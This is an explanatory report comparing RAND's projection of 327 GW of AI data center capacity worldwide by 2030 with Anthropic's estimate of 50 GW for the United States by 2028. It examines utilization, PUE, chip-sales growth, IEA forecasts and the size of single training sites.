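# RAND's and Anthropic's Estimates of the Gigawatts AI Will Need

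## What the two estimates say and what a gigawatt of AI capacity means

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized chips used to develop and run AI models. Electricity limits how many chips a site can operate, so the industry usually describes a data center by its power capacity, the most power it can draw. Capacity is commonly measured in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In 2025, two American organizations estimated how much capacity AI would need within a few years. RAND's estimate was 327 GW, and Anthropic's was 50 GW.

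RAND, a policy research institute, published the larger estimate in January 2025, and it covers the whole world. According to RAND's newsletter summary, *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), AI data centers could need 10 GW of additional capacity in 2025 alone, more than the total power capacity of Utah, and a total of 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) explains that these figures assume the supply of AI chips keeps growing exponentially. RAND calculated how much power AI would need if that growth continued, which is a weaker claim than predicting that the world will build 327 GW.

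The smaller number comes from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, and covers only the United States. Anthropic's *Build AI in America*, a policy report from July 2025, puts the need at a minimum of 50 GW by 2028. It presents the number both as a forecast, saying the American AI sector is "on track to require" 50 GW, and as a requirement, saying the country "must be prepared to operate" that much to keep pace with AI growth elsewhere. The report's argument depends on the second reading, which makes the number conditional on a goal. A reader who thinks the United States could meet that goal with less, or who does not share it, has little reason to treat 50 GW as a need. When Anthropic repeated the figure in *Covering electricity price increases*, it replaced 2028 with "the next several years".

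The two estimates conflict much less than they seem to. RAND's projection for 2028, which Anthropic cites, is 117 GW worldwide. Anthropic's 50 GW would be about 43% of that, a plausible share for the United States, which has the most data centers. Most of the gap between RAND's 327 GW and Anthropic's 50 GW arises because RAND's figure includes two more years of exponential growth and covers the whole world.

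The organizations themselves differ more. RAND is a nonprofit that does research for clients and sponsors, whose opinions its publications do not necessarily reflect, according to RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026). Anthropic buys computing power on a very large scale and would gain directly from faster permits. It long relied on cloud partners such as Amazon and Google, but in November 2025 it announced a $50 billion plan for its own data centers in Texas, New York and other places, as reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025). *Build AI in America* is largely a list of steps for the federal government to take, and Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* applauded the Trump administration's commitment to streamline permitting for data centers and energy. RAND also suggested simpler permitting for power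 plants, transmission lines and data centers, so its policy advice does not set it apart from Anthropic. Anthropic's 50 GW estimate deserves checking because it opens the argument for a policy request, but that does not make it wrong. A company that trains frontier models knows its own plans better than outsiders do, and Anthropic drew partly on internal research.

### From gigawatts to terawatt-hours

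A gigawatt is a rate, like the speed of a car. The amount of electricity that a data center uses over a year is more like the distance driven, and statistical agencies usually report it in terawatt-hours (TWh). A year has 8,760 hours, so one gigawatt running without a pause uses 8.76 TWh. Real data centers do not run flat out. Demand from users rises and falls, machines need maintenance, and operators hold spare capacity in case equipment fails. Average power drawn, as a share of power capacity, is called utilization, and the conversion is:

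electricity per year (TWh) = capacity (GW) × 8.76 × utilization

Anthropic's 50 GW would use 438 TWh in a year at full power, or about 307 TWh at 70% utilization. The table compares these amounts with total US electricity use in 2025, which was 4,195 TWh according to Energy Information Administration (EIA) data reported in Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026).

| Utilization of 50 GW | Electricity per year | Compared with total US use in 2025 |
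|---|---|---|
| 100% | 438 TWh | 10.4% |
| 70% | 307 TWh | 7.3% |
| 50% | 219 TWh | 5.2% |

Current data center electricity use is harder to measure because nobody meters all the sites together. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) starts from shipments of servers and chips, models how much power each type draws, and adds cooling and other building systems. It estimates 192 TWh for 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity, and a partly projected 22% rise in 2025, which implies about 234 TWh. *Powering Data* (Kim et al., 2026) gives a lower estimate of 180 TWh for 2024, and *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) gives a little over 200 TWh for 2025, also lower.

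By the Berkeley figures, 50 GW of AI capacity at 70% utilization would use about 30% more electricity than all American data centers used in 2025. At 50% utilization, it would use slightly less than they did. There is little evidence for any particular utilization rate. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use around 50% of the grid connection capacity they request, but warn that this figure is not well documented and that the industry is trying to increase utilization. They use the same 50% to convert their 2030 forecast of 649 TWh a year, an average draw of 74 GW, into 148 GW of connection capacity. At 70% utilization, the same electricity use would require only about 106 GW, so the choice of utilization rate alone changes the capacity forecast by about 40 GW.

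### What the gigawatts include

Some forecasts cover only critical IT power, meaning power for servers, chips and networking. Others cover the whole facility, including cooling and losses in power distribution. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total facility power divided by critical IT power. Smith and colleagues estimate that in 2024 the average PUE was about 1.15 for American facilities serving AI equipment and 1.45 for all American data centers, largely because AI sites use more efficient liquid cooling. At the AI average, 50 GW of critical IT power means roughly 57 GW for whole facilities. Mistakenly using the average for all data centers would give more than 72 GW.

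Sources define "power capacity" differently. In the Berkeley glossary, it means the power a site can supply to its IT equipment, while "grid interconnection capacity" means the power requested from the utility, which also covers cooling and a design margin. Elsewhere, "power capacity" often means the draw of the entire site, as it does here. The forecasts behind Anthropic's 50 GW figure also differ in what they count. One, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, excludes cooling and other building systems. Another, an earlier Berkeley range of 74 to 132 GW for the United States in 2028, covers data centers of every kind.

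That earlier range raises a different problem, that of separating AI from a data center's other work, such as storing files, running websites and processing payments. Most statistical systems do not measure AI data centers separately, according to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026), so published totals usually cover the whole sector. This makes it easy to compare figures that cover different things. For example, *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) compares its projection for leading AI operators with an International Energy Agency (IEA) forecast of 945 TWh for all the world's data centers.

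AI's share is rising quickly, so the error from mixing the two, though still large, should shrink. The IEA found that electricity use at AI-focused data centers grew 50% in 2025 while the whole sector's grew 17%, according to TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026). In the main Berkeley forecast, AI servers account for 55% of American data center electricity in 2030, not counting their share of the cooling and networking.

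AI data center capacity is more concentrated in the United States than data center capacity in general. In the figures of Kim et al., the United States, China and Europe together used about 85% of the world's data center electricity in 2024, which puts the American share at roughly 44%. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) identifies 13.8 GW of AI-oriented capacity worldwide in 2024, of which 9.2 GW, or 67%, was in the United States. Deriving an American number from RAND's world total requires choosing a share, and using 67% instead of 44% makes the result about 50% larger. The territory a figure covers can also go unstated when another document cites it. ITU, for example, gives RAND's estimate of about 21 GW for AI data centers in 2025 directly after two figures for the United States, without saying which territory it covers.

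A power plant's nameplate capacity is its maximum rated output. EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) reports that developers plan to add 86 GW of capacity to the American grid in 2026. That is more than Anthropic's 50 GW, but it would not necessarily cover it, because some projects slip or fail, old plants close, and a solar farm produces nothing on a winter evening when demand peaks.

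RAND estimates how much capacity remains after such losses and calls the result net available capacity. According to TechRepublic's summary, American plans for 2030 come to 300 GW of nameplate capacity. About half would feed the grid, and the other half would sit "behind the meter", on the customer's side of the grid connection, like gas turbines at a data center. After RAND allows for completion rates, retirements and reliability, 82 GW remains, a little over a quarter. Homes, factories and other users will compete with AI for that capacity. The calculation also assumes that data centers never reduce their draw when the grid is short of power. If some of them did, the same power plants could serve more data centers.

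### Training and inference

AI companies use electricity mainly for training and inference. In training, chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model until it has learned the patterns in the data. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write software. A single request uses very little energy compared with a training run, but requests arrive continuously, and their number grows with the number of users.

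Training the largest models is difficult for the grid because it concentrates demand. Developers mostly train such a model in one data center, where they can physically link the chips to work as a single machine. Anthropic expects one training run to use a 2 GW data center in 2027 and a 5 GW data center in 2028. RAND projects up to 1 GW in a single location in 2028 and 8 GW by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a range of 4 to 16 GW for the largest runs in 2030 in *Power demands of frontier AI training*. These forecasts differ by a factor of four or five for any one year, but all of them describe a site far larger than an ordinary data center. Most data center campuses in Texas, including planned ones, are below half a gigawatt, and Crosier and colleagues calculate an average of 0.225 GW. A 5 GW site would equal about 22 average campuses and would add more than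 5% to the main Texas grid's record demand, all at one location.

Such a site needs power plants and transmission lines that can deliver 5 GW to one place, so national totals are of little use in planning it. Spare capacity three states away does not help if no line connects it to the site. New transmission lines in the United States have taken more than ten years on average since 2005, according to figures Anthropic cites. One late approval can delay the whole project, although some on-site generation may let part of it start earlier.

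Developers have more freedom in choosing where to run inference. Many uses of AI work better when the data center is near the customer, because the reply comes sooner. A company can therefore spread inference over many smaller sites and choose places where the local grid has spare capacity.

Inference also reduces the electricity that a gigawatt of capacity uses over a year, because operators have to install enough servers for the busiest hours and much of that equipment sits idle the rest of the day. Smith and colleagues assume that by 2030 inference servers will do on average only 20% of the computing they are capable of, compared with 80% for training servers, and that an idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power. Even if a busy server drew its full rated power, an inference server would then average 36% of that rating and a training server 84%. Smith and colleagues also expect training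 to fall from about 35% of AI server power in 2024 to 20% in 2030. With that mix, AI servers as a group would average less than half their rated power, which would make 70% utilization a high assumption for Anthropic's 50 GW. These inputs are uncertain, however, because they come mainly from conversations with industry experts. Some of those experts thought that idle servers in AI data centers might draw as much as half their rated power, because operators keep them ready to respond quickly.

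Dividing the load among smaller sites does not help much either if they are close together. In July 2024, a voltage disturbance in Northern Virginia, which has the country's largest concentration of data centers, caused 60 of them to disconnect from the grid simultaneously. They averaged only 25 megawatts (0.025 GW) each, but their disconnection left the grid with a sudden surplus of 1.5 GW, and operators had to make emergency adjustments.

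## RAND's projection of 327 gigawatts worldwide by 2030

*AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, a RAND report by Konstantin Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Lennart Heim, extends the growth in the world's supply of AI chips to project that all AI data centers will need 327 GW in 2030. It also extends the growth in the computing that developers use to train their largest models, which gives a separate projection of up to 8 GW for a single site that year. One such site would account for only about 2% of the total, so the 327 GW depends almost entirely on how many chips the industry makes and sells.

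### From chips to gigawatts

The calculation needs a starting point, a conversion from chips to power, and a growth rate. RAND starts from about 21 GW in 2025, of which 10 GW is new that year. That implies about 11 GW in 2024, somewhat less than the 13.8 GW that *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* identified. News coverage sometimes confused the addition with the total. TweakTown's headline, *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*, omits the word "additional" and so gives about half of RAND's total for that year.

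Analysts estimate power demand by multiplying the number of chips by the maximum power of each, then adding the power used by servers, networking and cooling. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the chips' share of an AI data center's power at about 40%, so the whole facility needs roughly 2.5 times what the chips draw. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Colossus, the largest AI system in March 2025, used 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. If the paper's trends continue, the leading system of 2030 will need about 4.5 kilowatts per chip. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, but each one also draws more power, so power demand grows faster than the number of chips and more slowly than their combined computing power.

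RAND's projected total grows from 21 GW in 2025 to 327 GW in 2030. On average, it multiplies by about 1.73 each year, doubling every 15 months. Growth slows slightly, from a factor of 1.8 a year before 2027 to just under 1.7 after 2028.

A simple model gives nearly the same series. In it, the industry adds 10 GW in 2025, each year's addition is 1.68 times the previous one, and nobody retires old chips.

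| Year | RAND's total | Total in the simple model | Added that year in the simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 21 GW | 21 GW | 10 GW |
| 2026 | | 38 GW | 17 GW |
| 2027 | 68 GW | 66 GW | 28 GW |
| 2028 | 117 GW | 113 GW | 47 GW |
| 2029 | | 193 GW | 80 GW |
| 2030 | 327 GW | 327 GW | 134 GW |

RAND projects that nearly two thirds of the 327 GW will be added in 2029 and 2030. Comparing the projection with what the industry has built by 2026 or 2027 therefore tests only its small early part.

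RAND's projection includes 134 GW of capacity added in 2030, or about 30 million chips at 4.5 kilowatts each. Pilz and colleagues calculate that manufacturers could produce between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips a year by then, so the number is high but within the range. Money looks like a tighter limit. Pilz and colleagues expect a 9 GW system in 2030 to need $200 billion of hardware, plus about $10 billion per gigawatt for the facility, which comes to roughly $32 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the capacity added in 2030 would cost about $4.3 trillion. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest commitments when RAND's report came out, was to spend up to $500 billion over four years. Cheaper hardware would reduce the cost, but AI would still have to earn far more than it did in 2025 for anyone to pay it.

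Like the total, RAND's figure for one site is conditional. It assumes that training will continue to scale as it has. RAND noted that more energy-efficient chips might reduce the power needed. Much of the report covers obstacles that could prevent the growth, such as four- to seven-year waits for grid connections in places like Virginia. RAND doubted that the United States could supply its share of the 327 GW without reforms.

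RAND's newsletter describes 68 GW of AI capacity in 2027 as "almost a doubling" of the world's data center power requirements in 2022. Data centers of every kind had 88 GW of capacity in 2022, so the comparison makes sense only if the 68 GW is added to that, for a total of 156 GW.

RAND's method starts from chips rather than the data centers that developers say they will build. This is an advantage because developers often propose more sites than they finish, and some ask several utilities for power for the same project. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of the proposed data centers above 100 megawatts, and half of those to reach their planned capacity. It concludes that only 25% of the planned power will be in use. That is probably too low, because it counts a site that falls short of its plan as using no power.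 London Economics International, a consultancy working for an environmental group, calculated that data center forecasts for the United States alone would take 90% of the world's chip supply through 2030, CIO Dive reported, which suggests that the forecasts are inflated. RAND's method avoids that mistake, although it can still overestimate how many chips there will be.

### Different starting points and growth rates

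Epoch AI has the best current estimate of installed AI power, and it is higher than RAND's. Epoch AI uses chip makers' financial reports and other disclosures to estimate how many chips of each type the five largest manufacturers have sold since 2022. It multiplies each count by the chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to account for everything else in the facility. This gives about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State. On RAND's path, the world would not reach 30 GW until the middle of 2026.

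The 30 GW is the most those chips could draw if all of them ran at full power at once. Some had probably not reached a working data center by the end of the year. The total also depends heavily on the multiplier of 2.5, which comes from a single type of Nvidia server. The chips themselves account for about 12 GW, so a multiplier of 1.75 would bring the total down to RAND's 21 GW. RAND's figure for 2025 therefore seems to have been about right or somewhat low.

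By 2030 the growth rate matters more than the starting point, because growth compounds.

| Growth per year | 2030 total, starting from 21 GW in 2025 | 2030 total, starting from 30 GW in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 78 GW | 111 GW |
| 1.5 times | 160 GW | 228 GW |
| 1.73 times (RAND's average) | 327 GW | 467 GW |
| 2 times | 672 GW | 960 GW |

All of these growth rates have some support. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that chip production could grow by a factor of 1.3 to 2 each year until 2030. CSIS, a Washington think tank, gives the same range for graphics processors, the most common AI chips, in *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*. It cautions that the top of the range assumes no friction anywhere in the supply chain, including in advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory and one of the main bottlenecks. The IEA found that electricity use at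 AI-focused data centers grew 50% in 2025, which matches the second row. An analyst could choose any of these rates in good faith, and the highest gives a total more than eight times as large as the lowest does.

Other forecasts for 2030 fall in the lower half of the table. Bain (2025), a consultancy, expects computing to require up to 200 GW worldwide, half of it in the United States. Reaching 200 GW from RAND's starting point would take growth of 1.57 times a year instead of 1.73, a small difference in the rate that lowers the total by 127 GW. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, writes for Epoch AI that American AI data centers could reach 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so 100 GW there would mean roughly 140 GW worldwide.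 It is not clear which trend Ostrovsky means, because the same article says data center power requirements are doubling every year, and at that pace the United States would pass 100 GW in early 2028.

### What chip sales suggest

Chip sales offer a more direct test of the growth rate. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Their power demand grows more slowly, because each generation of chips does more work per watt. Epoch AI estimates that hardware efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year, which implies that power demand grows by a factor of about 1.8 a year (2.5 divided by 1.4). Pilz and colleagues measured a slower improvement in leading systems, a factor of 1.34 a year, which implies that power demand grows by a factor of about 1.9.

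These rates describe growth in yearly sales. Even if sales stayed flat at 10 GW a year, the installed total would climb from 21 GW in 2025 to 71 GW in 2030. The right comparison for the 1.8 is therefore the 1.68 in the simple model above, which is also a growth rate for yearly additions. Recent sales have grown faster than RAND's projection requires. If they kept growing at that pace, the same model would reach about 410 GW in 2030.

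The installed total has also kept up. Epoch AI reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. Dividing by the same 1.4 suggests that power capacity grew about 1.9 times. At that rate, the world would have gone from 30 GW to around 40 GW by mid-2026. The conversion is rough because older, less efficient chips remain in use.

So far, the evidence from chips supports RAND's projection, but the pace of growth may not hold until 2030. In 2023 the computing power sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year, more than twice as fast as it has since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, although they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Even a modest slowdown would put the total below RAND's projection. If growth in sales fell from 2.5 to 2 times a year, with the same gains in efficiency, the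 total in 2030 would be about 185 GW instead of 410 GW.

### The International Energy Agency's lower forecast

The IEA forecasts electricity use instead of capacity, and it covers all data centers. According to *The Environmental Impact of AI Servers and Sustainable Solutions* (2026), the IEA's 2025 forecast had data centers' electricity use growing about 15% a year, from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030, when that would be about 3% of the world's electricity. In its World Energy Outlook of November 2026, the IEA raised the 2030 figure to about 1,000 TWh under governments' stated policies. That is an average draw of 114 GW.

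RAND's 327 GW is a maximum, so a fair comparison with the IEA's projection uses terawatt-hours. At 50% utilization, 327 GW of capacity would use about 1,430 TWh a year. Epoch AI finds that the AI data centers it tracks typically average 60% to 80% of their capacity, which would raise the total to between about 1,720 and 2,290 TWh. At any of these rates, AI alone would use much more electricity than the IEA expects for AI and all other computing together.

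Some forecasters are closer to RAND. Columbia Business School collected projections of the electricity all data centers will use in 2030, which range from 612 to 1,591 TWh. It attributes the spread to uncertain efficiency gains, inconsistent reporting and different modeling methods. RAND's 327 GW fits within that range only at low utilization, and even then it leaves little of the projected total for data centers that do not run AI.

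The IEA expects data centers to use roughly 500 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, or 375 TWh. At 50% utilization, that would take about 86 GW of new AI capacity, whereas RAND's series adds 306 GW over the same years. For 306 GW to use only 375 TWh, the new data centers would have to run at an average of 14% of capacity, and companies would not spend trillions of dollars on chips to leave them idle that much of the time. Utilization therefore cannot explain the gap, which comes from RAND and the IEA projecting different amounts of construction.

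Adding 86 GW to either starting point gives 107 to 116 GW in 2030, or growth by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 a year. That is well below the growth indicated by chip sales since 2024, and below the 50% growth the IEA found in AI-focused electricity use in 2025. The IEA expects a slowdown because of delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. RAND described several of the same obstacles but left them out of its calculation.

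Extrapolation doesn't account for limits until they appear in the data, and by 2030 the limits on money and power would be far tighter than in 2025. Forecasts like the IEA's depend on estimates of how much the limits will slow growth, and companies have found ways around some of them. Ostrovsky describes how xAI brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days by installing gas turbines. A total between RAND's and the IEA's seems more likely than either. Reaching 327 GW would take three or four more years of growth at nearly the recent pace, at a scale where each year's additions cost trillions of dollars.

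### One training site of 8 gigawatts

The jump from up to 1 GW at a single site in 2028 to 8 GW in 2030 is growth of about 2.8 times a year, much faster than the 1.73 for the total. Training is a different trend. The computing that goes into the largest models has grown 4 to 5 times a year, and the power a site needs depends on how much of that growth other improvements absorb:

growth in power = growth in computing ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in the length of training runs)

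Pilz and colleagues divide the yearly growth in computing, about 4.2 times, by the growth in efficiency (1.34 times) and in the length of training runs (1.4 times), so power grows about 2.2 times a year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found the same rate in data on past models. The paper started from Gemini Ultra, a Google model that needed about 35 megawatts to train, and calculated that the largest training run would reach 1 gigawatt in 2028.

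Growth of 2.2 times a year is still short of 2.8, and part of the difference may come from the dates. At 2.2 times a year, an eightfold increase takes a little over two and a half years, so a developer that needed 1 GW early in 2028 would need 8 GW late in 2030. Longer training runs may also explain some of the difference, since a run that takes twice as long needs half the power for the same amount of computing. But runs cannot lengthen indefinitely. Pilz and colleagues calculate that on the current trend the largest runs of 2030 would last 16 months, longer than is efficient, since better chips and methods would appear before they finished. If runs stopped getting longer, power would have to grow about three times a year to sustain the same growth in computing, enough to produce the full eightfold increase in two years.

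*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which Pilz published with a different group three months after the RAND report, uses a different kind of data and projects that the leading system will need 9 GW by June 2030. Pilz and colleagues collected details of 500 AI systems built between 2019 and 2025 and found that the power needs of the leading ones doubled every year, from 13 megawatts in 2019 to 300 megawatts in 2025. The agreement between the two papers is only modest support for RAND's projection, because Pilz and Heim worked on both and the dataset covers 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity. Pilz and colleagues considered 2 GW in 2028 likely to be feasible, but they doubted that anyone would build a 9 GW site. They expected one to face severe problems with permits, equipment and possibly local opposition.

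Construction has run ahead of their trend, which put the leading system at 600 megawatts in June 2026 and 1 GW in June 2027. In September 2026 the largest operating site was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with an estimated 946 megawatts. By November a site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had passed it with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Both figures are for critical IT power, while the trend covers whole facilities. With Epoch AI's default overheads of 40% for Colossus 2 and 20% for New Carlisle, the sites would need about 1.3 and 1.2 GW, and Colossus 2 would still be the larger. The estimates are too rough to show which site is larger, because Epoch AI expects its figures for critical IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time.

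A site of more than 1 GW thus exists well before 2028, although its owner may divide it among many jobs instead of using all of it for one training run. An 8 GW site by the end of 2030 is less certain. The largest site Epoch AI lists, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts of critical IT power in the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 GW for the whole facility. An 8 GW site would be about three times as large. That growth would be slower than the recent pace, since the power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. But Epoch AI lists planned sites only once construction has started, and nobody has started building one close to 8 GW.

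Supplying power to such a site would also be hard, because the largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW. RAND pointed out that developers could instead split a training run among several locations, and some have already trained models that way on a smaller scale. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers. The run would still need 10 GW in total, but each site would need less than 1 GW from its local grid. Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts first, however.

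## Anthropic's claim that the United States needs 50 gigawatts by 2028

Anthropic supports its figure of 50 GW with three outside forecasts of how much power data centers will need in 2028, and with its own estimate of what the leading American developers will need to train their largest models and run them for users. *Build AI in America* gives no calculation of the total from these inputs. The total is fairly well supported, but the claim that one training run will need 5 GW in 2028 is much weaker.

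### The outside forecasts

Forecasts of AI's power demand have risen quickly. Anthropic notes that in 2023 the equipment maker Schneider Electric expected AI data centers worldwide to need 14 to 19 GW in 2028. By Epoch AI's count of chips sold, the world passed that level before the end of 2025.

Anthropic cites three newer forecasts, which SemiAnalysis, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and RAND published between March 2024 and January 2025. They measure different things, so the table converts each to American AI capacity. It also includes a later forecast from the laboratory.

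| Forecast for 2028 | Original figure | Conversion | American AI capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 56 GW of critical IT power | PUE of 1.15 | 64 GW |
| RAND, US share of all data centers | 117 GW worldwide | 45% | 53 GW |
| RAND, US share of AI chips | 117 GW worldwide | 72% | 84 GW |
| Berkeley, December 2024 | 74–132 GW, all US data centers | 55% for AI | 41–73 GW |
| Berkeley, June 2026 | 106 GW, all US data centers | 55% for AI | 58 GW |

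The two RAND rows differ only in the American share. Anthropic cites the share for all data centers, which is almost half, but the share for AI is larger. Epoch AI puts it at 72%, and SemiAnalysis's forecast of 80 GW worldwide implies 70%. Using the lower share makes Anthropic's estimate smaller. Most of the converted forecasts are above 50 GW, which fits Anthropic's wording of "at least".

The 55% in the Berkeley rows is the laboratory's forecast of AI servers' share in 2030. The share will probably be lower in 2028, but the figure leaves out the servers' cooling and networking, so the two errors partly cancel.

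The forecasts agree partly because they share inputs. RAND and the Berkeley laboratory both start from chip supply, so a mistake about how many chips the industry will make would skew both forecasts in the same direction. RAND took its growth rate from Epoch AI researchers, who thought chip production could grow about 70% a year, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI wrote with EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute. EPRI does not say where RAND got its starting point. If it came from SemiAnalysis, Anthropic would have at most two independent forecasts.

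The laboratory's 2026 update changed its forecast for 2028 very little. Smith and colleagues now expect American data centers to use 464 TWh that year, near the middle of the earlier range. At the laboratory's usual assumption of 50% utilization, that takes 106 GW of capacity. They give a new range only for 2030, of 521 to 843 TWh, or 9.5% to 15.3% of American electricity, with a main forecast of 649 TWh. Much of the upper end comes from servers that are used more heavily or draw more power while idle, so capacity would not have to grow in proportion to electricity use.

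The change is small because two large changes offset each other. Market analysts have cut their forecasts of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half, but they now expect each chip to be more powerful and more expensive. The main forecast assumes that every custom AI chip, such as Google's TPUs, goes to an American data center, although Google rents out TPUs in Taiwan and the Netherlands. Cutting shipments of all AI chips to the United States by 15% would lower the forecast for 2030 to 578 TWh.

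Utilization affects Anthropic's estimate more. If data centers averaged 70% of their capacity instead of 50%, using 464 TWh a year would require only 76 GW of capacity, and AI's 55% share would be 42 GW.

Even an accurate forecast would not show that the country needs 50 GW. Anthropic wants the United States to keep pace with the world, so it calculates the figure by applying the current American share to a projected world total. That total depends heavily on American companies, because they buy most of the chips. If they bought fewer, the world's capacity would probably grow more slowly, and the same share would take fewer gigawatts. Anthropic does not estimate how much capacity the American lead requires, or what the country would lose if it had only 40 GW.

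### Growth from 5 gigawatts

EPRI published its estimate in August 2025, a month after Anthropic's report. It put American AI capacity at about 5 GW and expected more than 50 GW by 2030, two years after Anthropic's date. To grow from 5 to 50 GW in five years, capacity must multiply by 1.58 each year. To do so in three years, it must multiply by 2.15 each year, which is faster than any of EPRI's methods supports.

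One method extends the recent growth in installed Nvidia chips, adjusted for efficiency, and gives 60 GW in the United States by 2030. Assuming that chip production grows 70% a year gives 70 GW. EPRI gets 50 GW if the largest technology companies keep raising their capital spending by about 40% a year, as they did in 2025, and 30 GW if spending grows by only 5% a year, as Bloomberg Intelligence forecast. Spending has already exceeded that forecast, which was for AI investment to rise from $371 billion in 2025 to $525 billion in 2032. By May 2026, annual spending was approaching $1 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*.

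EPRI assumed 10 GW worldwide at the start and attributed half of it, 5 GW, to the United States. Half of RAND's 21 GW for 2025 would be more than 10 GW, twice EPRI's U.S. figure. The gap is mostly because RAND's 21 GW includes everything the industry added during 2025, while EPRI's worldwide figure is close to RAND's 10.7 GW for the beginning of the year.

Timing also explains much of the gap between EPRI's and Anthropic's estimates. If the United States had 5 GW of AI capacity at the start of 2025, growth of 64% to 70% a year would bring it to 22 to 25 GW at the start of 2028 and 36 to 42 GW at the end. Anthropic's "by 2028" could mean either date, though the RAND figure it cites appears to be for the end of the year. EPRI's assumption that half of AI capacity is American is also probably too low, because the United States has 75% of the computing power in a dataset of large AI systems that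 EPRI cites. With that share, the country would have started 2025 with 7.5 GW, and the same growth rates would give 54 to 63 GW at the end of 2028.

Newer chip counts make 50 GW look easier to reach. Epoch AI's estimate of 30 GW worldwide at the end of 2025 implies about 22 GW in the United States, if the country's share of power matches its share of computing power. By mid-2026 the American total would have been roughly 29 GW. If facility overhead is smaller than Epoch AI assumes, by enough to bring its estimate down to RAND's 21 GW, the American total for mid-2026 falls to about 20 GW.

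| American AI capacity in mid-2026 | Reaches 50 GW at 1.9 times a year | Reaches 50 GW at 1.35 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 29 GW | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 20 GW | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |

Recent chip sales imply the faster rate, and the slower one is close to the International Energy Agency's forecast. In three of the four cases, the United States passes 50 GW before the end of 2028. However, these totals include chips that do not yet have a building or a grid connection.

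### The 5-gigawatt training run

Anthropic's 50 GW estimate starts with the 5 GW it expects one training run to use in 2028. The company reasons that "a handful" of American developers will need similar capacity, for a total of 20 to 25 GW, which implies four or five developers. It adds that many experts expect inference to use at least as much power as training. If the two use equal amounts, the total is 40 to 50 GW, so it reaches "at least 50" only if training uses the full 25 GW or inference uses more power than training.

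The 5 GW figure has little published support. Anthropic cites a paper by Tim Fist and Arnab Datta and a law firm's article about what leading AI companies expect, both from October 2024. It summarizes them as pointing to 5 GW between 2028 and 2030, then adopts the earliest year based on its own unpublished projections. EPRI notes that Anthropic had earlier predicted 5 GW training runs, spread over several sites, by 2027. By July 2025, Anthropic had lowered its projection for 2027 to 2 GW.

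In the paper that is the source of Epoch AI's range of 4 to 16 GW for 2030, EPRI estimates that the largest training run will need 1 to 2 GW by 2028. EPRI expects the power for such runs to grow 2.2 to 2.9 times a year from about 100 megawatts in early 2025, with a central estimate of 2.6 times. At the central rate, the largest run would need about 1.8 GW at the start of 2028 and 4.6 GW at the end. A 5 GW run late in the year is therefore possible on EPRI's assumptions, but only if training power keeps growing without a pause.

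Construction has not kept up with that schedule. Anthropic calculated that a large training site would take up to two years to build, and that developers would need permits by 2026 to open it by 2028. The largest site under construction is due to reach about 2.7 GW in the spring of 2028, so a 5 GW training run that year would almost certainly have to combine several sites. EPRI reports that Google has already trained models across different metropolitan areas, which suggests this is feasible but also weakens Anthropic's argument that training needs huge amounts of power in one place.

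Money is less of an obstacle. EPRI calculates that $371 billion buys about 10 GW of AI capacity. At that price, 5 GW would cost about $37 billion a year over five years, a typical life for AI servers, before electricity and the cloud provider's profit. Anthropic already spends at nearly that rate, though that money also has to pay for serving customers. Josh You of Epoch AI puts its spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

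Multiplying by four or five companies is reasonable. EPRI cites a forecast that all training in 2030 will take about five times as much computing as the largest single run, which would turn 5 GW into 25 GW. But the multiplication assumes that every competitor can match the leader in the same year, which has rarely been true of data centers.

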